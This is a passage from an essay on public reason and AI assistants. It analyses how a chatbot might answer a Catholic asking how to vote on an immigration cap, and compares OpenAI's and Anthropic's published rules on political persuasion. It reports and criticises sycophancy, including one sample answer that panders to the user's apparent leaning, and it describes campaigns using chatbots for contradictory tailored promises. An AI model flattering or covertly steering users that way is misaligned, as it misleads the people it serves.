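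If this is right, AI removes an advantage that convergence theorists claimed over the consensus view, but it does not make public reason a better source of assurance. People would have to judge each other's good faith by evidence that AI cannot easily produce. A politician who defends a mosque in front of supporters who oppose it risks losing votes, no matter who wrote her speech. A record of obeying unwelcome court rulings for years is even harder to fake.

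The inference also doesn't affect the other benefits of learning about people's doctrines. A Christian who uses a chatbot to understand her Hindu neighbour's objection to a law does understand it better, even if her knowledge is no longer proof that she means well. In *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility*, Kogelmann and Robert Wallace argue that engaging in moral disagreement is enough to maintain good will within a community. That gives her a reason to talk to the neighbour too, because having the whole argument with a chatbot instead would show him no good will.

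### One law or several

Convergence theorists don't object when a Christian, a Rawlsian and a Nozickian hear different reasons for the same welfare policy. But suppose an assistant tells Catholics that their Church's teaching supports a ban on assisted dying, and tells utilitarians that their theory supports making it legal. The two groups have reasons for opposing laws, and nothing the assistant has said justifies either law to everyone.

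If both answers are accurate, though, the assistant has only described a disagreement that already existed. Convergence theorists want people to know about such disagreements, because a religious objection may be a defeater. But these answers cover only what each doctrine favours most, and a law can pass Gaus's test without being anyone's favourite. For example, the Catholics and the utilitarians might all prefer a law funding better care for the dying to no such law. A user who asks only what her doctrine supports may never learn this, and the two groups may seem to have less in common than they do.

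Making contradictory promises to voters is worse than giving them different reasons. A campaign could use a chatbot to promise religious voters that its candidate will ban assisted dying and secular voters that he will legalise it. In a public speech, each group would hear what he promised the other and could hold him to it, but private chats hide the contradiction. Requiring shared reasons would not prevent this, just as it would not stop a company from favouring one party. A public record of what the chatbot tells different groups would expose the contradiction.

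### The same few models

The opposite worry is that assistants will make political argument too uniform. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that language models are "converging" media, which tend to bring people's views of the world closer together. Matthews contrasts them with "diverging" media such as the printing press, which spread religious dissent in sixteenth-century Europe, and social media, which shows each user different posts. A language model behaves much the same for everyone until a user supplies some context.

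Matthews's main example is a dispute on X over whether a woman shot dead by an immigration officer in Minneapolis had been trying to run him over. Users asked Grok, and it answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models of the time gave similar answers. Grok replied publicly under the posts, so people on both sides could see its answer. That is much closer to a shared reason than the same answer in a private chat would be.

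American television once had this kind of uniformity. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network news programmes. Viewers got much the same picture of events, but it was narrow and relied heavily on official sources. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, after the country's mood had changed, Smith could have said the same things without trouble.

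Matthews is not fully confident in the prediction, mainly because of sycophancy. The tests in which models shifted towards the user's declared politics strengthen that doubt. The prediction is also more plausible for facts than for values. Both consensus and convergence theorists should be glad if people who disagree about immigration can agree on what a video shows. It would be less welcome if they all got the same opinion about how many immigrants to admit, because reasonable people weigh the relevant values differently.

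Political argument could also become more fragmented between doctrines and more uniform within each. A chatbot might give Catholics, Muslims and libertarians quite different arguments while giving every Catholic the same version of Catholicism. If a popular model misreads an encyclical, it misleads far more Catholics than a parish priest who makes the same mistake. Even an accurate model could narrow a tradition by always favouring one respectable interpretation, for example by giving Muslim users only Hanbali rulings. This should trouble convergence theorists in particular, because their view starts from what each person believes. If one company's model has shaped the beliefs of millions of people, their agreement on a law is weaker evidence that their traditions support it.

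### AI that looks for common ground

Instead of giving each person a separate argument, an AI system can help a group write one statement together. Researchers at Google DeepMind built such a system, the Habermas Machine, and published their experiments in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
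2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the statements that do best.
4. The members vote for a statement and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.

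Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. The results held in a demographically representative British sample. By contrast, the ordinary chatbots in the comparison with deliberative polls left the gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged.

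The machine does not fully fit either the consensus or the convergence view. It produces a single text for everyone, as a consensus theorist would like, but it selects that text by predicting who will endorse it, whatever their reasons. Suppose the supporters of the safety net used it and agreed that nobody should go hungry for lack of work. The Christian could accept this because of Isaiah and the Rawlsian because of fair cooperation. The machine also lacks the veto convergence theorists want, since the winner of a ranked election may still be unacceptable to someone. An earlier version came closer to a veto when its designers tried a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied participant.

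Tessler and colleagues are cautious about using the machine with larger groups. Their experimental groups had at most five members, and a statement that a thousand people can endorse may be too bland to guide a decision. They propose dividing a thousand people into a hundred groups of ten, finding common ground within each, and then combining the groups' statements in stages. People could read each stage's statements and see where their objections had disappeared.

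The participants in the 2024 experiments also never spoke to each other, since everything passed through the machine. Tessler and colleagues think this may have made people more candid, because nobody had to face the group's disapproval. But it also kept them from building trust and empathy by talking, and it is still unclear whether people will stand by an agreement they reached without meeting.

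## What could an assistant say in a single conversation?

Suppose a country is about to vote on whether to cut residence permits for newcomers from 90,000 to 60,000 a year. The limit would cover relatives of people who already live there, but not asylum seekers. A woman tells a general-purpose AI assistant that she is Catholic and asks how she should vote. Earlier in the chat, she complained that her town was changing too fast.

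### Paragraph 2241

The Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its teaching, covers immigration in paragraph 2241. The American bishops' conference edition, USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, says that richer nations must, "to the extent they are able", welcome foreigners seeking security and a living they cannot find at home. It also says that political authorities may, for the sake of the common good, attach "various juridical conditions" to the right to immigrate, especially conditions about immigrants' duties to their new country.

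People who want a particular conclusion tend to quote only one half, but even those who quote both can get them wrong. A blogger on the religion site Patheos describes them as two duties, the second being to secure the border and enforce the law. But the second half describes what governments *may* do, so a country that set no conditions would not violate it. A rich country would violate the first half if it turned away people in need whom it could have taken in. The duty to welcome depends on what the country can manage, for which neither half gives a number, and it does not obviously cover a software engineer who has a good job at home and wants a better one.

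Other Catholic sources have the same structure. The principles in *Migration & Catholic Social Teaching*, from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, include a natural right to migrate when people cannot live with dignity at home and a right of countries to regulate immigration consistently with the common good. CAPP-USA, a Catholic group that promotes the Church's social teaching, writes that the Church insists on both compassion and enforcement. Aleteia's *What does the catechism say about immigration* (2025) says that the Church's principles are clear but that finding the precise way to live by them is harder.

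Some Catholics think that even this account is too welcoming to immigrants. WM Review's *What does the Catholic Church say about immigration?* disputes that Catholic teaching requires open borders, and warns that churchmen who criticise right-leaning governments risk oversimplifying that teaching. The article comes from traditionalist critics of the present hierarchy, so although it is good evidence of disagreement among people who call themselves Catholic, it is poor evidence of what the Church now teaches. An assistant should not give it the same weight as the Catechism unless the user turns out to be a traditionalist.

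### Four answers

The assistant could leave her religion out and give only shared civic reasons:

> The measure would cut permits from 90,000 to 60,000 a year. Supporters say towns need time to build homes and schools. Opponents say hospitals need the workers and the limit would keep families apart. You could start by asking how much each of these concerns matters to you, then look at whether the cut would ease the housing shortage.

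A consensus theorist could accept every reason in this answer, since people of any religion can weigh housing against family life. It is debatable whether a limit on newcomers concerns basic justice, but if it does, Rawls would want the woman to have reasons like these before she votes. A convergence theorist would also accept these reasons, but would call the list incomplete because her religion may give her others that matter more to her. What the answer says is honest, but she presumably mentioned that she was Catholic because she wanted the assistant to take it into account.

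A second answer argues from her religion to a conclusion:

> As a Catholic, you should vote no. Your Church teaches that prosperous nations must welcome the foreigner, and Christ said, "I was a stranger and you welcomed me." This measure would turn away 30,000 strangers every year.

The teaching is real, and the quotation is from Matthew 25. On the consensus view, they could not publicly justify a decision about the measure, though nobody has to keep them out of a private chat. On the convergence view, they could give her a reason, but it may not be sufficient. Moderate idealisation would add the part about conditions to what she knows, since she would only have to read to the end of the paragraph to find it, and it might change her mind. The answer also omits the words about what a country is able to do and assumes that all 30,000 people lack security or a living at home, so it fails the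 conditions on fidelity and omission. A recommendation to vote yes that quoted only the second half would fail them too.

A third answer explains both parts of the teaching hypothetically:

> Catholic teaching gives you questions to ask about this measure, but it doesn't settle the vote. I'm explaining the teaching, not endorsing it. If you accept paragraph 2241 of the Catechism, a rich country must do what it can to welcome people who can't find safety or a living at home. Its government may also set legal conditions on immigration for the common good. So a lot depends on whether your country can keep taking 90,000 people a year, and on who would lose a place. The limit would affect relatives of people who already live here, but not asylum seekers. Catholics who accept all of this still disagree about limits like this one. I can go through the evidence on housing with you, or look up what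 your bishops have said.

This answer comes closest to what a convergence theorist would want, because it starts from her beliefs and gives her what she needs to find her own defeaters. It also meets the four conditions for honest argument, if what it attributes to the Church is accurate. A consensus theorist would point out that the Catechism still cannot justify the measure to her atheist neighbour. But the answer also directs her to ask how many people the country can take and who would lose a place, and he can consider both questions too.

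She might reasonably complain that she asked how to vote and did not get an answer. The assistant can get closer to one without choosing for her. If she thinks the country can easily house 90,000 newcomers a year, and that many of the people the measure would turn away are in need, the teaching counts against the measure. If she thinks the towns receiving newcomers can no longer cope, the teaching leaves her free to support the cut.

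The last answer takes its cue from her remark about her town:

> You're right to worry about how fast your town is changing, and your faith supports you. The Church lets governments limit immigration for the common good, and it expects newcomers to respect the country that takes them in. You can vote yes with a clear conscience.

Its description of the Catechism contains no false statement. We see the fault only when we change what she hopes to hear. If she had mentioned that her parish helped refugees, the same assistant would have quoted the duty to welcome and told her that she could vote no with a clear conscience. On the convergence view, this has the weakness of justificatory populism, since her other beliefs might defeat the argument. It is made worse by the promise of a clear conscience, which an assistant has no standing to make. Conversations about religion may be especially prone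 to this fault. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic study of how people ask its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

### What the vote does not settle

None of these answers shows whether the state may impose the limit. Gaus's test compares a law with having no law on the subject, which here would mean open borders. The woman may well think that a limit of either 60,000 or 90,000 is better than none. If so, both are in her eligible set, and her Catholic reasons for preferring one only help her decide how to vote. A libertarian who believes in free movement would prefer open borders to either limit, and his objection would defeat both.

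For convergence theorists, the woman's religion could also defeat the present limit if she concluded from the Catechism that the limit was unjust. But her religion could not give people who do not share it a justification for a cut.

Immigration raises a further problem for both camps, because a border law binds people who are not citizens. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a democratic state must justify its border controls to the outsiders it keeps out as well as to its own members. If he is right, this measure must also be justified to a nurse in Manila who wants one of the 30,000 permits, and neither the Catholic's reasons nor her neighbours' housing shortage would necessarily be enough for the nurse. Rawls worked mainly with a closed society whose members are born into it, so his account of public reason gives little guidance here. An assistant can answer a voter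 without resolving this, but it should avoid suggesting that a measure is justified to everyone because it could be justified to every citizen.

### A debate, a memory and a speech

Now suppose the woman asks for the strongest Catholic argument in favour of the measure, because she has to defend it in a parish debate. She then expects a one-sided answer. The obvious argument relies on the common good and the limits of what a country can manage. A less familiar one starts from the first item on the bishops' list, a right to find opportunities in one's own homeland. If a rich country recruits a poor country's nurses, the people they leave behind may find it harder to live well at home. An opponent could reply that the measure does nothing to improve conditions in the poor country and takes away a choice the nurses now have.

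Even in a debate speech, the assistant should not claim that the Catechism requires a limit, because it only permits one. "A Catholic may support this measure" is a weaker slogan than "a Catholic must", but it is the strongest claim the text supports. It is also harder for her opponent to attack, since he will probably have read the first half of the Catechism's paragraph.

Memory of earlier conversations changes the case more. Suppose a user doesn't mention religion when she asks how to vote, but the assistant has a record of her asking for a reading for her daughter's First Communion. She is probably Catholic, though she might have been helping her husband's family with the ceremony. If the assistant answers from the Catechism without saying so, she cannot tell why she got that answer, and she may assume that everyone gets it.

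In October 2026, OpenAI added rules on memory to its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should not use what it remembers "merely because it is available". It should keep what a user said apart from what it has inferred. If a user asks how it used remembered information, it should answer fully and correctly. When something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask.

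*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, summarises the same part of the document as telling the model to work such information in silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible when the assistant leaves bacon out of a recipe because it remembers that the user is vegetarian, but it would be wrong when the question is about a vote. A duty to explain when asked would not help much, because she has no reason to ask about something she has not noticed. The rule on sensitive matters fits her case better. The assistant could give the civic answer and add, "You once asked me about a First Communion, so if Catholic teaching matters to you here, I can explain that too."

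Cornelißen also describes a rule that information suitable for a private reply may not belong in a message to other people. In the Model Spec's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal this. Similarly, if the Catholic woman asks for an email to her colleagues about the referendum, the draft should not mention her religion unless she asks for that.

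In the last variation, she is a member of parliament who wants a speech that supports the cut and refers to her faith. The assistant would be writing in her voice, so the claim "my Church teaches this, and I believe it" would be hers, and nobody would think that the assistant vouches for it. The speech therefore needs no disclaimer, but the assistant should make sure that she can sincerely say what it has written.

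Like the legislator who wanted to quote Isaiah, she will also need reasons for citizens outside her faith, and the assistant can offer some with the first draft. For example, if an average household has 2.5 people, admitting 30,000 fewer newcomers a year would reduce the number of homes needed by about 12,000. Another member can dispute that calculation, or argue that the country needs immigrants to build homes, without taking a position on the Catechism.

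### A libertarian and a carbon tax

The same approach works without religion. Suppose a man says that he is a libertarian and asks whether he should support a tax on carbon emissions. A fair answer might run:

> It depends on which libertarian ideas you accept and what the government does with the money. Robert Nozick thought a polluting activity should be able to cover the cost of compensating the people it harms. A carbon tax makes polluters pay, but it compensates nobody unless the money reaches the people they harm. Murray Rothbard wanted courts to treat pollution as a violation of property rights, and he would have rejected the tax. The evidence that emissions warm the climate is the same whichever view you prefer.

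The answer may give libertarians on either side of the carbon tax debate less support than they expected. A libertarian cannot reject the tax just because it is a tax, since libertarians also object when one person damages another's property. But an actual carbon tax would probably not meet Nozick's standard. Much of the harm from climate change happens in other countries, and a government that returns the revenue to its own citizens does not compensate people harmed elsewhere, such as a farmer in Bangladesh.

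A carbon tax can fall short of a libertarian's ideal and still pass Gaus's test. He might rank full compensation first, a carbon tax that funds an income tax cut second, no law third, and a carbon tax that funds new government programmes last. The tax that funds the income tax cut is then justified to him because he prefers it to no law, but the tax that funds new programmes is not. An assistant that asked only whether libertarianism "supports carbon taxes" would miss this difference.

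Libertarians have no authoritative text like the Catechism, so the assistant has to name whose theory it is using and let the user say whether he accepts it. Consensus theorists would prefer this answer to the Catholic one, because almost everyone agrees that people should not damage what belongs to others, and citizens can discuss how that applies to emissions without first settling whether Nozick was right about property. A pandering answer would tell the user that the tax is theft and play down the climate evidence, as Grok sometimes did for the sceptics in Timoneda's test.

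### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that bear on these answers. Applied to the Catholic woman's conversation, they come out roughly as follows.

| Answer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared civic reasons only | Yes | Yes |
| Both parts of the teaching, put hypothetically | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided Catholic argument that she requested | Yes, unless it targets a person or group | Yes |
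| One-sided Catholic argument that she did not request | No | No |
| Argument fitted to the vote she seems to favour | No | No |

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Model Spec lets a model take a side when someone asks it to and otherwise requires it to approach questions objectively. The Spec also tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear, which rules out the answer fitted to her complaint about her town. These rules describe what OpenAI wants, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow them.

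An earlier version, published in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), applied similar rules to political examples. If a user asked whether the government should tax the wealthy more, the model was to give the main arguments on each side. But it was to write an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys if a user asked for one, and to take up the challenge "Taxes are bad. Change my mind". A request for the strongest Catholic argument for the parish debate looks like another of this kind. However, the model was never to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and OpenAI listed selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways of steering. That rules out the second answer, in which the assistant recommended voting no and quoted half a paragraph.

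The 2025 document put a stricter limit on tailored persuasion. The model was not to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and neither users nor developers could override this rule. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two girls says he is interested in AI policy and is thinking of voting for Candidate X, and he asks the model to change his view. The approved reply declines to engage in "tailored political persuasion" but offers information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate. OpenAI reasoned that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

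The new document probably keeps much of this. Mowshowitz compared it with an older version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. In the October 2025 version, one red line forbids using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

If so, the woman's position is odd. She may ask for the Catholic case for the measure, as one view among many, but not for a letter to persuade the Catholics in her street, although the letter could consist of the same paragraphs. The 2025 rule is about manipulation, but one of its examples of a forbidden request is a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, with no mention of any trick. By that standard, Gaus's remark to his colleague about virtue theory would be suspect if it concerned an election. The open and honest letter to a Muslim neighbour, which would meet the four conditions,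 would also be suspect.

OpenAI's argument about pretence is good because an assistant cannot check who is asking for a letter or where it will go. A campaign could order a thousand versions. However, the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that tailoring is less effective than presenting many factual claims, some of them inaccurate. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed a persuasive speech for a candidate as long as it addressed a broad audience. A ban on tailoring can limit some abuses, but it leaves inaccurate claims to the rules on honesty.

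Developers who built products on OpenAI's models had more freedom under the 2025 rules. A developer could tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. An app for Catholics could presumably argue against immigration limits in the same way. The app would fail the disclosure condition, because the user would not know that somebody had chosen the conclusion in advance. Within ChatGPT, however, OpenAI barred outside developers' instructions from introducing biases that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and a separate policy prohibited political campaigning with its models.

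A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version resembles the philosophers' idea of moderate idealisation. OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to consequences she has overlooked. But the model must not treat its prediction of what she would decide "as a decision the user has already made". So the assistant should show the Catholic voter the other half of paragraph 2241 and let her decide what to make of it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A conversation about a Catholic's vote would be a better example than most, because reasonable people could disagree about how much the assistant should say.

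### What Anthropic's constitution allows

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document about Claude's character and values that Anthropic uses in training, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Claude is not lying when it argues a side or writes something persuasive at a user's request. Nor is it lying when it answers within a framework that is clear from the context, such as when it explains what a religious teaching means to believers. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz mentions Anthropic's term for such speech, "performative assertions", which also covers playing devil's advocate.

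This is the most direct permission in either company's rules for arguing in a user's own terms. If the woman asks what her Church teaches about immigration, the framework is clear, and Claude can answer without repeating that it does not vouch for the teaching. But she asked how she should vote, and "As a Catholic, you should vote no" could be a report of what Catholicism implies or a recommendation from Claude. She may hear it as both. So the third answer has to say "if you accept" the teaching, even though she has already said she is Catholic.

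Askell and colleagues compare Claude's position in political disputes to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and keep its opinions on heated ones to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for a position it does not hold, in terms that the position's supporters would recognise. In the parish debate, that means making an argument that Catholic supporters of the measure would accept as their own, which is a stricter test than quoting accurately.

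The constitution's general standard on manipulation is that Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason, and may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Askell and colleagues add a useful check, that if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The answer fitted to the woman's complaint fails this check, because Claude would have to tell her, "I quoted this half of the paragraph because you seemed to want to vote yes."

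The check works less well for an influence the model has not detected. A model that has learned to agree with users may pick the half of a text that suits the user and be unable to report it. Outsiders would have to test for this by varying what the user hopes for and comparing the answers.

The two companies' rules differ most over messages for other people. Suppose the woman asks for an honest letter to her Muslim neighbour about the referendum. Under Anthropic's standard, Claude would have to judge whether the letter would mislead or exploit him. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the model would decline and offer a letter for a general audience. Anthropic's approach allows more legitimate persuasion between neighbours, but it also requires the model to recognise a campaign from a single request, which will often be impossible.

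Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust its defaults, including balance, but they may not turn it against the interests of the people using it. A debating app could therefore have Claude argue only one side. It is less clear what Claude should do in an app from a Catholic lobbying group whose users know who runs it and still expect a full account of their Church's teaching. Although users can see the group's name, they can learn from it only that the group has a view, and a Catholic who asks the app what paragraph 2241 says still needs to be given both halves of it.
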